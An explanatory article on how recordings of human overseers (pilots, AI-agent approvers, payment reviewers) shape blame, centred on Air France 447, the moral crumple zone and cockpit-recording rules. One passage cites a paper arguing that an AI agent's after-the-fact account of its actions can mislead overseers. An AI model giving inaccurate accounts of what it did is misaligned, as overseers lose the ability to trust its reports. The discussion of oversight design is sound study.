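# Recording the people who oversee automated systems, and who the records blame

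## How human overseers are recorded and how blame is assigned

A human overseer is a person who watches an automated system do most of a task, approves its outputs or takes over when it fails. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, test drivers supervise self-driving cars, and office workers approve decisions that software proposes. Many overseers are recorded while they work. Cockpit recorders capture pilots' voices and control inputs, cabin cameras film drivers, and workplace software logs what office workers click and how long each case stays open.

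After a crash or a serious mistake, investigators, courts, employers and journalists use these recordings to decide what caused the incident and who is responsible, a process called incident attribution. The recordings can count for or against the overseer. Footage of a driver looking away is evidence of inattention, while a log showing that a warning came too late is evidence against whoever designed the warning.

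### Three kinds of record

An operator record holds data about what the overseer did, such as video, voice, gaze, control inputs, clicks and time per case. One common form is the approval log, which shows that a named person authorised an action a system proposed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a design for software teams that use AI agents to check code. The design includes logs that keep every AI classification "permanently tethered to the human operator who authorized its deployment".

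A system record holds data about what the machine sensed, computed, displayed and did. A working-conditions record holds data about what the organisation decided: staffing, workload, targets, training, permissions, disabled safeguards and known faults. A record's custodian is whoever holds it and controls access to it.

A hypothetical case shows how much the three can differ. A company uses an AI agent to prepare supplier payments, and a reviewer, Marta, approves each one before it is sent. One afternoon she approves a €48,000 payment to a fraudster's account.

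- Operator record: Marta opened the case at 15:42, clicked "approve" nine seconds later and never opened the invoice. A manager who reads only this will think her careless.
- System record: the agent took the new account number from an email, and its check against the supplier register timed out. The screen showed a green "verified" tick anyway. An engineer who reads only this will see a software defect.
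- Working-conditions record: the company expects 600 approvals a shift and cut the second reviewer in March. Three weeks before the loss a colleague reported that the tick appeared even when the check failed, and a manager postponed the repair. An auditor who reads only this will blame management.

Reading all three together does not automatically clear Marta of blame. She had 45 seconds for each of the 600 payments in her seven-and-a-half-hour shift, but took an average of nine. If her colleagues also average nine seconds, that pace is normal for the job, and her employer could have known it. If they average forty, she bears some responsibility. Her log alone cannot settle this because it does not include her colleagues' times.

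An AI agent can also write a fluent explanation of what it did. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on how psychological vocabulary misleads the people who govern AI agents, argues that policymakers should not accept such self-reports and should rely on records that the surrounding infrastructure captured at the time. On that view, Marta's company needs the log of the timed-out check and can't use the agent's later account instead.

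### Who uses the records, and by what standard

The same nine seconds can support different findings, because each forum asks its own question.

| Forum | Question | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What would prevent a recurrence? | No legal fault to prove; investigators look for every contributing factor |
| Criminal court | Did this defendant commit an offence? | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including the state of mind the offence requires |
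| Civil court | Who should pay for the harm? | Usually "more likely than not"; in negligence, whether a party took reasonable care |
| Employer | Should this worker face discipline? | Company policy, within employment law |
| Press and public | Who did this? | No formal standard |

Civil law can divide responsibility among several parties. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) write that developers face product liability, the institutions that deploy a system face negligence claims, and users face contributory negligence. A criminal court cannot divide responsibility this way because it must find each defendant guilty or not guilty.

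Reasonable care is hard to define for an overseer. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* starts from the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L. Suppose a minute of Marta's time costs 50 cents and one payment in 5,000 is fraudulent. The expected loss on a €48,000 payment is €9.60, so a one-minute check is worth making. But spending a minute on every case would take ten hours, which is longer than her shift. The company could have hired someone to help at low cost, but Marta could not have checked every case herself. Who bears B therefore matters as much as its size, and only the working-conditions record contains the figures.

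Htin also warns that when nobody can say what a reasonable overseer would have done, hindsight bias tends to lead courts to infer from the accident itself that someone neglected a precaution. An operator record may well make this worse, because whoever replays it knows which of the 600 cases was the bad one, while Marta did not know at the time.

Employers are in an awkward position because the company that judges the worker often also keeps all three records and could be a defendant itself. Some employers follow a "just culture" policy, which punishes recklessness and intentional harm but not honest mistakes.

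### Why rare failures are hard to watch for

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring when an automated system usually works. If the payment agent makes one error in 3,000 cases, Marta encounters one every five shifts. After seeing 2,999 correct proposals in between, she comes to expect that checking will find nothing. If she misses the error, she may not hear about it for months, so missing it doesn't correct that expectation. Researchers attribute this more to attention than to character. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites earlier human-factors work which found that people give less attention to the channels a machine handles.

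Operators can lose skill as well as attention. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, so the operator is least ready when needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, summarised in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found that as automation took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take back control. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

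In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent and recorded their gaze, pulse, cursor movements and keystrokes. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes failed visibly. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them.

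The amount of activity in a log is therefore weak evidence of whether an overseer was scrutinizing the system or neglecting it. As Dissanayake and colleagues point out, a person who clicks nothing may be reading carefully. A laboratory study of this kind cannot reproduce months of uneventful supervision, but it does show that activity data provides little information about judgment.

People disagree about how far complacency excuses anyone. In the same team's interviews with 12 regular AI users, some said they knew perfectly well that they had stopped checking, and one called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that, when busy, they might not even notice. The distinction matters in law because recklessness generally means knowingly taking a risk, but a log can look the same in both cases.

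### The moral crumple zone

The best-known account of misplaced blame began with autopilots. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced American autopilot lawsuits from the 1950s onward. Designers mostly did not take on more liability, even as their machines did more of the flying. A federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

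The individual cases are more mixed than that summary. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the wake of a jet, and the court faulted the pilot for not using the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot with an unguarded switch, but the manufacturer was not held liable because its manual contained a warning. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, the manufacturer lost because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned as it disengaged.

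Whether the pilot or the manufacturer was blamed depended largely on the evidence. Elish and Hwang observe that a case against a manufacturer is likely to succeed with physical evidence, but crashes destroy most of it. They add that malfunctions became harder to prove once electronic parts replaced mechanical ones. So some pilots may have been blamed partly because there was no good record of what the system did. Elish and Hwang call an operator in this position a "liability sponge".

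Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a technology by absorbing the blame for a system over which they had limited control. Her main examples are the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed the reactor had too much water. The control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

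Elish's counterexample to this pattern is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s and whose manufacturer took the blame. The press reported those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault, and the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. She expects crumple zones to form soon after highly publicised accidents. Her article covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and not legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how common the pattern is.

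Writers in 2026 have applied the idea to people who review AI outputs. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a nurse blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a lender whose AI agent proposes freezing customers' accounts while one person reviews about 300 proposals a day. They argue that the lender stays accountable for the freezes, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of a failed oversight design. On this view, an approval log that an employer would use against the reviewer becomes evidence against the employer. They offer this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between the company behind an agent and the agent's reviewer. The argument also depends on facts outside the log,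 such as how much time each case needs. Reviewing 300 cases in eight hours leaves 96 seconds for each, which may be enough for a simple reminder but far too little for a disputed debt.

The public also readily blames the AI itself, which Killoran and Park would treat as a clue to what went wrong in the organisation. In their lead case, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that an algorithm had systematically denied necessary care. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Records of what the reviewers saw and did could support or defeat such a defence.

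### Four claims about records and blame

"The record shifts blame onto the overseer" can mean at least four things. They are compatible, but different evidence counts against each.

The recording may show a real lapse by Marta, in which case she deserves some of the blame. The way to test this is to compare her with other trained people who have the same screen and workload. If they would have acted as she did, or if the warning came too late for anyone to use, the recording does not show a lapse.

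A recording may increase the blame placed on an overseer by making that person more salient. Viewers of a cabin video see the overseer's face but not the engineers. An experimenter could test this by giving one group the footage and another group the same facts in writing. Equal blame in both groups would count against the claim. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people shifted responsibility onto the human member of a human-AI team, although the scenarios gave no apparent reason to do so. The group without footage is needed because this general tendency may explain some of what looks like the effect of a camera.

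A third possibility is that the record covers the overseer but omits what designers and managers did. One can test this by giving decision-makers the missing records on the system and working conditions and seeing whether their judgment changes. If decision-makers with the full record blame the overseer just as much, the omission didn't affect the blame. In real cases, one can sometimes compare what people concluded before and after fuller data came out.

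Selective release is a narrower charge than omission. Facts can be omitted without anyone deciding to leave them out, perhaps because nobody built a log of them. Selective release requires that a custodian published the unflattering operator record while withholding other records that existed. Proving it requires a timeline of who held which records, who released them and under what obligation; a motive is not enough. The charge is weaker if the custodian also published material that damaged its own reputation, or if the police or a court released the footage. If the rest of the data later emerges and nobody changes their mind, the custodian may still have been selective, but the selection did not shift the blame.

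## Air France Flight 447 and two opposite verdicts on the same recordings

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Almost two years later, search teams raised both flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres. One held the last two hours of cockpit sound, and the other held about 1,300 kinds of measurement, including the pilots' control inputs. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but an appeal court convicted both companies in 2026. Both courts had the same recordings, so the recordings alone cannot explain why the verdicts differed.

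### The last four minutes

The times and values below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. At about 2:02 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest. A 32-year-old co-pilot with 2,936 flying hours was flying the aircraft from the right-hand seat. A 37-year-old co-pilot with 6,547 hours sat on the left and monitored the flight.

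The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow and sense its pressure. Shortly after 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked all three. The speed readings dropped sharply, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In normal law the computers prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law pilots get only a warning.

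| Time (UTC) | Crew | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Right-hand pilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up | Autopilot disconnects; aircraft rolls right |
| 2:10:16 | Left-hand pilot says "we've lost the speeds" | Nose is rising towards 11 degrees |
| 2:10:36 | Left-hand pilot has asked several times for a descent; right-hand pilot has lowered the nose, but not enough | Still climbing, at about 37,000 feet; left-hand speed display is valid again |
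| 2:10:51 | Right-hand pilot selects maximum thrust and pulls up | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 2:11:37 | Left-hand pilot takes control; right-hand pilot takes it back almost at once | Descending from a peak of about 38,000 feet |
| 2:11:42 | Captain returns | Within seconds the stall warning stops; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | | Recordings end, with the nose 16 degrees up |

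The control inputs implicate the right-hand pilot. The BEA simulated the aircraft's motion up to 2:10:54 and found that, without his inputs, it would have rolled gradually to the left while its pitch and altitude hardly changed. So his inputs, not the turbulence, caused the climb that slowed the aircraft. The investigators also considered whether a badly adjusted seat had made him pull back by accident, but they examined the seat's wreckage and found that its settings suited his build.

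The stall warning is harder to interpret. It first sounded at 2:10:10, in two bursts of less than a second each. It should have lasted longer, but the false speed readings raised the angle at which it triggered. A separate altitude alert then sounded for most of the time until 2:10:51, when the continuous stall warning began. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, and we can't tell from the voice recording whether they failed to notice it or heard it and disbelieved it.

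After the captain returned, the stall warning became misleading. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the right-hand pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he then made the mistake of pulling up, and the warning stopped.

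This design fault cannot explain the whole accident, because the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it became intermittent. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then. But the fault helps explain why the captain, who had missed the start of the emergency, did not recognise the stall either.

### What the right-hand pilot could see

The data recorder stored the speed on the left-hand display and on a standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, which the pilot flying the aircraft was looking at.

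The BEA partly reconstructed the right-hand speed from memory chips in other computers and from maintenance messages that the aircraft had transmitted automatically. Investigators could not establish exactly how long ice had blocked the right-hand probe, so they considered the longest and shortest possibilities. They concluded that the right-hand speed was wrong for up to 61 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the left. Some of the difference arose because the left-hand pilot, trying to help, switched his colleague's display to another speed source that was still wrong, just as the original one was about to recover.

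The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, mattered even more. The recorder logged when the bars were visible but not their position, so the investigators had to calculate it. They found that the bars had reappeared four seconds before the continuous stall warning, in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. At that moment the horizontal bar indicated that the nose should go up slightly. The right-hand pilot kept the nose close to the bar, though on average a little above it, and the BEA thought the bar had probably influenced him.

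At about the same time, another symbol on his display, an arrow that predicts the aircraft's speed ten seconds ahead, probably indicated acceleration. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Later he said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

From the recorded data alone, the pilot appears to have pulled up against a clear warning for no reason. The reconstruction makes it plausible that he was following the flight director, which matters in judging whether he was reckless or confused, though no reconstruction can establish where he was looking. It also doesn't fully excuse him, because the flight director was still set to hold the cruising altitude when he first pulled up. The crew also never started the airline's procedure for unreliable speed readings, which required them to switch the flight director off.

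The BEA recommended that regulators require recorders to store the right-hand displays and the position of the crossbars. It also repeated an earlier call for a camera facing the instrument panel, with strict confidentiality rules, and complained that ten years of similar recommendations had produced no real progress. Such a camera would record what the machine displayed, and the footage would probably have been more useful for defending this pilot than for accusing him.

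Investigators also could not find out how much the pilots had slept during their three days in Rio, so they could not assess fatigue, although nobody on the voice recording sounded drowsy.

### What the investigators made of the crew

Until 2011 the investigators had wreckage and the aircraft's automatic messages, but no record of what the pilots had done. The recommendations in their December 2009 report concerned flight recorders and the standards for certifying equipment against ice. In their July 2011 report, after reading the recorders, they recommended training in manual flying and stall recovery, better criteria for choosing a captain's replacement, and an angle-of-attack display. They also set up a group that included pilots, a doctor and a cognitive scientist to study the crew's behaviour. Unsurprisingly, the crew became a much larger part of the inquiry once there was a record of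 what they had done.

That group asked whether another crew would have responded in the same way. Marta's case needed this comparison with trained colleagues, and for Flight 447 there were data to make it. The BEA studied thirteen other flights on which A330 or A340 aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising.

The crew of Flight 447 were typical in some ways. The investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen other crews had applied the procedure for unreliable speed. The stall warning sounded in nine of the events, and crews who had met similar failures often said they found the warning surprising or inconsistent. But all thirteen aircraft stayed within safe flying limits. Their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents after a stall warning.

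A separate incident in 2003 on a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM came closer. Both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

So the sudden pull and the missed procedure look like ordinary human responses, but holding the nose up does not. The BEA similarly concluded that surprise could fairly easily explain the first pull, but not its persistence. The comparison is limited because the thirteen events were relatively short and were ones for which airlines had supplied data. Because those flights all landed safely, they also cannot show how often such a failure might end in a crash.

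The final report described the accident as a sequence of six events. One was the inconsistent speed readings, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do. The report then separately listed factors that explained those events, including the lack of high-altitude training and the absence of a clear message that the computers had detected conflicting speeds. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control, but not the cause. The BEA stated that its investigations are not intended to apportion blame, but a reader who stopped after the six events would think mainly about the pilots.

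### The headlines and Elish's reading

Some coverage did follow the investigators' order. The aviation trade article *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (AIN, 2012) cited the iced probes first and the "inappropriate control inputs" second.

According to Elish, American news outlets put the pilots in their headlines instead. Her example is a 2012 CNN story, which said the pilots did not know how to react and suffered a "total loss of cognitive control". That phrase came from the BEA's own conclusion. CNN reported only in the second half of the story that Airbus had recognised a problem with the probes and had begun to replace them. Putting the crew first changed the emphasis, and CNN didn't need to distort the report or hide any of it to do so.

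Elish treats the pilots as a moral crumple zone, though she accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. Her argument is about their job, which let their skills fade, as Bainbridge described, but required them to take over within seconds in an emergency. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the autopilot disconnects as designed and the crew then fails, only the crew can have malfunctioned under those rules.

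She contrasts this with how the industry had presented its aircraft. A 1986 article on the A320, an earlier Airbus with computerised flight controls, quoted an expert saying it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". On Flight 447, the pilots lost that protection just when they had to fly manually.

The BEA's findings support much of this. Certification assumed that a trained crew would respond correctly, but there was no defined method for checking that the training was adequate. However, the evidence suggests that the co-pilots may have lacked the relevant skills all along rather than lost them, since they had never trained in manual flying at high altitude or practised the unreliable-speed procedure there.

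The timing also fits poorly with Elish's expectation that crumple zones form soon after an accident. CNN told a simple story about the pilots three years after this crash, when investigators had already recovered the recordings and published a long analysis of the design and training problems. The recordings probably made that story easier to tell, since they showed in detail what the pilots said and how they moved the controls.

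### The dismissal, the acquittal and the conviction

The criminal case was against the two companies; all three pilots had died. The investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but it eventually went to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they later appealed against the acquittal.

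After an eight-week appeal trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the lower court's verdict on 21 May 2026. It held Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

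The courts therefore disagreed about causation. The trial court accepted that the companies had made mistakes but found it was not proven that those mistakes caused the deaths. The appeal court found that they did, through their effect on the pilots' actions. More cockpit data might not have settled the disagreement, because it depended on what the companies knew and did before the flight.

The SNPL, a French pilots' union, was a civil party in the case and so had an interest in the outcome. According to its summary, *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the appeal court faulted the companies over how they identified the risk from the Pitot probes, circulated safety information, and informed and trained crews for stalls at high altitude. The BEA had documented much of the history behind these points in 2012.

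Before the crash, between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents in which water or ice might have blocked at least two sensor probes during cruise. Nine of them happened in 2008. The stall warning sounded in six. Airbus concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and it kept the failure classified as "major", a category that did not require it to notify the regulator.

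After two such events, the airline Air Caraïbes decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and alerted the French authorities in September 2008. The European regulator, EASA, reviewed the problem with Airbus and decided in March 2009 not to make replacement compulsory. Airbus and Air France did decide to replace the probes, and the first aircraft got new ones on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

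The "major" rating was based on the assumption that crews were trained in a procedure for losing their speed readings. Both co-pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the rush of error messages they faced over the Atlantic. Their stall training had also been at low altitude, where the margin before a stall is wider, and pilots expect a stall warning when it is the point of the exercise.

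**Warnings to crews.** Airbus, the airline and the regulators exchanged much technical information about the probes, and pilots received some memos. But the BEA found that this feedback had not led crews to expect probe icing as a risk while cruising, and had not revealed that crews kept failing to apply the procedure. Airbus's 2007 bulletin to airlines recommending the newer probe mentioned better performance in severe icing, but the November 2008 revision left that out.

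Together these facts make the crew's failure look much more foreseeable. The companies and regulators tolerated the icing risk partly because pilots had a procedure for dealing with it, and each incident that ended safely seemed to confirm that this was reasonable. Yet in the events the BEA later examined, the crews had survived without applying the procedure, so the safe outcomes hid the safeguard's repeated failure. This is probably the best argument for treating the pilots' mistakes as a link in the causal chain instead of a separate cause that breaks it.

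The companies have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. The flight data substantially support them, since the aircraft would have stayed close to level without the right-hand pilot's inputs, and other crews had survived the same kind of failure. The regulator's decision not to require new probes also helps their case, as does the BEA's finding that the probes on this aircraft exceeded the certification standards. Newer probes might not have prevented the accident. They performed better in ice in a February 2009 comparison by the manufacturer, Thales, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions that aircraft meet at high altitude.

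"Solely and entirely" is a strong phrase given that evidence. The investigators found failures by both the crew and the organisations around them, and they could not fully explain why the right-hand pilot kept pulling up. The phrase makes more sense if the court saw his response as a foreseeable result of poor preparation and confusing instruments, as Madec's remark about the causal chain suggests. A civil court dividing compensation among everyone at fault might have assigned the pilots a share of the blame.

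Airbus (2026) announced on the day of the ruling that it would appeal the conviction to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, noting that the judgment contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. No report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. The Court of Cassation reviews points of law and does not retry the facts, so it is unlikely to reinterpret the recordings. It could still overturn the conviction if it finds that the appeal court misapplied the law on causation.

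## Rules that limit the use of cockpit recordings

The judges in the Flight 447 case could use cockpit recordings, which international aviation rules reserve mainly for preventing accidents. Those rules rest on a bargain in which pilots accept microphones in their workplace and governments promise to restrict how employers, regulators, courts and the public can use the recordings.

### The bargain behind the voice recorder

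In the 1950s, David Warren, an Australian government scientist, proposed recording voices in the cockpit after crashes of the Comet jet airliner had left investigators with little evidence. Australian pilots objected that the device would spy on them. Australia still became one of the first countries to require cockpit voice recorders, after an inquiry could not explain a 1960 crash in Queensland.

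The intrusion was easier to accept because early recorders kept only the last 30 minutes of sound and let the crew erase it once they had landed and set the parking brake. American rules also bar the aviation regulator from using the recording to fine pilots or act against their licences.

Later recorders kept the last two hours, but they can still record over an incident if the aircraft lands safely and nobody cuts the recorder's power. This happened in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737. Europe already required 25 hours on newly built large airliners. Congress ordered the same for U.S. airlines later that year, with a 2030 deadline for existing aircraft. Pilots' unions objected on privacy grounds, because 25 hours can cover conversation from several flights, nearly all of it irrelevant to any accident.

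### What Annex 13 protects

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Paragraph 5.12 lists the records that a state must not release for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains how far the protection extends.

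| Record | Protection under Annex 13 |
|---|---|
| Cockpit audio and video | Applies whoever holds the recording; states must never release it to the public |
| Transcripts of those recordings | Applies whoever holds them, but investigators may print relevant parts in the final report |
| Witness statements, medical details, air traffic control recordings, investigators' analysis, draft report | Applies only while the investigating authority has custody or control |
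| Flight data, such as speeds and control inputs | None once an Annex 13 investigation has begun |

The last row matters a great deal for blame because the voice recording and the control inputs are both records of the operator, but only the voice recording is protected. A litigant can therefore learn fairly easily what a pilot did with the controls, but must argue for access to the words that might explain why.

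Annex 13 also does not define a cockpit recording, as IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, points out in *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023). Most states apply the protection only to installed recorders, so a video from a pilot's own phone could be made public without restriction. The federation wants the rule to cover any recording of the cockpit or its occupants, on any device.

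### How the balancing test works

Suppose a passenger injured in a runway accident sues the airline and asks for the cockpit audio. The deciding authority, probably a court in this case, first identifies the public interest at stake, which here is the administration of justice. Public curiosity would generally not be enough. The court then confirms that paragraph 5.12 covers the record and asks whether the passenger could get the information elsewhere. Air traffic control recordings, for example, should still be available from the provider.

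The next threshold applies only to legal and disciplinary proceedings. The recording must be necessary to settle a "material fact in question", meaning a disputed fact that is important to the outcome. If both sides accept that the aircraft landed too fast, the passenger does not need the audio to prove it. If they dispute whether the co-pilot warned the captain, and no other evidence can settle it, the request meets this threshold.

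The court weighs the competing interests only after that. The factors include how sensitive the recording is, whether the people on it consent, whether safeguards could limit its spread, and whether it suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. ICAO also recommends that the court record its reasons, so that crews can predict how later courts will treat them.

ICAO assigns no weights to these factors and concedes that there is "no easy formula". In favor of secrecy, a decision-maker considers whether there is a "reasonable possibility of safety information becoming unavailable". ICAO suggests consulting past cases and statements from people in the industry about their concerns. A reasonable possibility is a low bar, and some of the evidence for it would come from people who benefit from secrecy.

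### Annex 19 and just culture

Annex 19 covers safety management outside accident investigations, including the routine use of recordings. Under its principles, states should give special protection to compulsory recordings made in a cockpit or at an air traffic controller's desk, because people may experience them as an invasion of privacy that other professions do not face. The exceptions resemble those in Annex 13. A state may allow disclosure where the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime, or where the benefit to justice or safety outweighs the harm.

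These exceptions follow the logic of the just culture policies that some employers use. European Union law defines the standard more exactly. It protects front-line staff from punishment for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An honest mistake can still lead to retraining.

The definition leaves open how to tell an honest mistake from a negligent one. The psychologist Neil Johnston proposed a substitution test in the 1990s, and James Reason, a researcher on human error, popularised it. An investigator imagines someone with comparable training and experience in the person's place, seeing the same information as events unfold. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the individual is inappropriate.

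The comparisons with Marta's colleagues and with other A330 crews were both a kind of substitution test, and they show that the test depends on records of people who did not have an accident. Without those records, an assessor who already knows how badly the real decision turned out has to guess what a comparable professional would do. The test can also be too generous, because a whole profession may share a dangerous habit. In that case, passing the test clears the individual but not the employer who tolerated the habit.

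### Why Canadian courts doubted that pilots would fall silent

The usual argument for protecting cockpit recordings is that pilots will speak less freely if a court might later hear them. Canadian judges have considered this argument because Canadian law makes the recordings privileged but allows a court to order disclosure when the interests of justice outweigh the privilege.

In 2005 an Air France A340 ran off a runway in Toronto and burned, though all 309 people on board survived. In the litigation that followed, an Ontario judge ordered disclosure of the cockpit recording, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2010. The judge did not believe that the possibility of a lawsuit would keep professional pilots from saying what was essential to their own and their passengers' safety.

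The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022). An Air Canada A320 had struck the ground short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm in 2015, and passengers sued. The pilots could not remember parts of what they had said. The court voted seven to two to uphold an order giving the parties the recording under confidentiality conditions. The lower court had found that disclosure on those terms would not seriously discourage pilots from talking. The dissenting judges gave more weight to the privilege and to the other available evidence.

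The Canadian reasoning is persuasive about emergencies, when pilots have to talk to each other to stay alive. It is weaker for interviews with investigators after an accident, where a frightened witness can say less. It also concerns limited disclosure to the parties in a lawsuit, which is much less intrusive than a broadcast. Neither side has strong data, partly because the best evidence of how freely pilots talk is on recordings that researchers mostly cannot hear.

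Pilots' associations worry more about leaks, which bypass any balancing test. In 2011 a French author published unreleased cockpit dialogue from Flight 447, and the BEA condemned the publication. In March 2015, within two days of the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, *The New York Times* reported that the voice recorder showed one pilot had been locked out of the cockpit. Pilots' associations protested. The investigation later confirmed that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately, but even an accurate leak can damage the bargain in which crews accept recording in return for confidentiality, because it shows them that the promise may not be kept.

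### Air India Flight 171 and one paraphrased exchange

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London took off from Ahmedabad and came down within a minute. Only one of the 242 people on board survived, and 19 people on the ground also died. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), which the Indian authority published a month later, gives this sequence from the flight data:

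| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | Aircraft lifts off |
| About 08:08:42 | Fuel switch for engine 1 or 2 goes from "run" to "cutoff"; the other follows about a second later |
| About 08:08:52 | Engine 1 switch returns to "run" |
| 08:08:56 | Engine 2 switch returns to "run" |
| About 08:09:05 | One pilot sends a mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | Recording ends |

Both engines had begun to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover. Investigators had two hours of cockpit audio and published two sentences paraphrasing it. According to the paraphrase, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The report does not identify the speakers, quote their words or give the time of the exchange.

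The bureau wrote in its foreword that using the report for anything but prevention could lead to "erroneous interpretations". India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the report contained no conclusion. But the exchange sounded like an accusation and a denial, and it spread fast. The headline of an AFP story in Fortune, *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025), also included the phrase "confusion between pilots". Aviation News Online's *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds* put the paraphrase in quotation marks, as though a pilot had asked, "Why did he cut off?" Within days *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, in US officials' early assessment, the recording suggested the captain had moved the switches. The Indian bureau criticised selective and unverified reporting, and the head of the US National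 Transportation Safety Board called the media reports premature and speculative.

Even without the audio, the flight data would have led people to suspect the crew, because pilots normally move these switches by hand. The exchange drew attention to the individual pilots but did not include the information readers needed to judge them. It is also ambiguous, because the pilot who denied moving the switches may have been telling the truth, lying or unaware of what he had done. The other pilot may have seen a hand on the switches, or may have noticed only that the engines were losing power.

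Indian pilots' associations replied that the investigation seemed biased towards pilot error and condemned public speculation about suicide. The Federation of Indian Pilots and Captain Sumeet Sabharwal's father petitioned India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry led by a retired judge. At a hearing in November 2025 the judges, who were reading the same two sentences as the journalists, told the father that the preliminary report did not blame his son.

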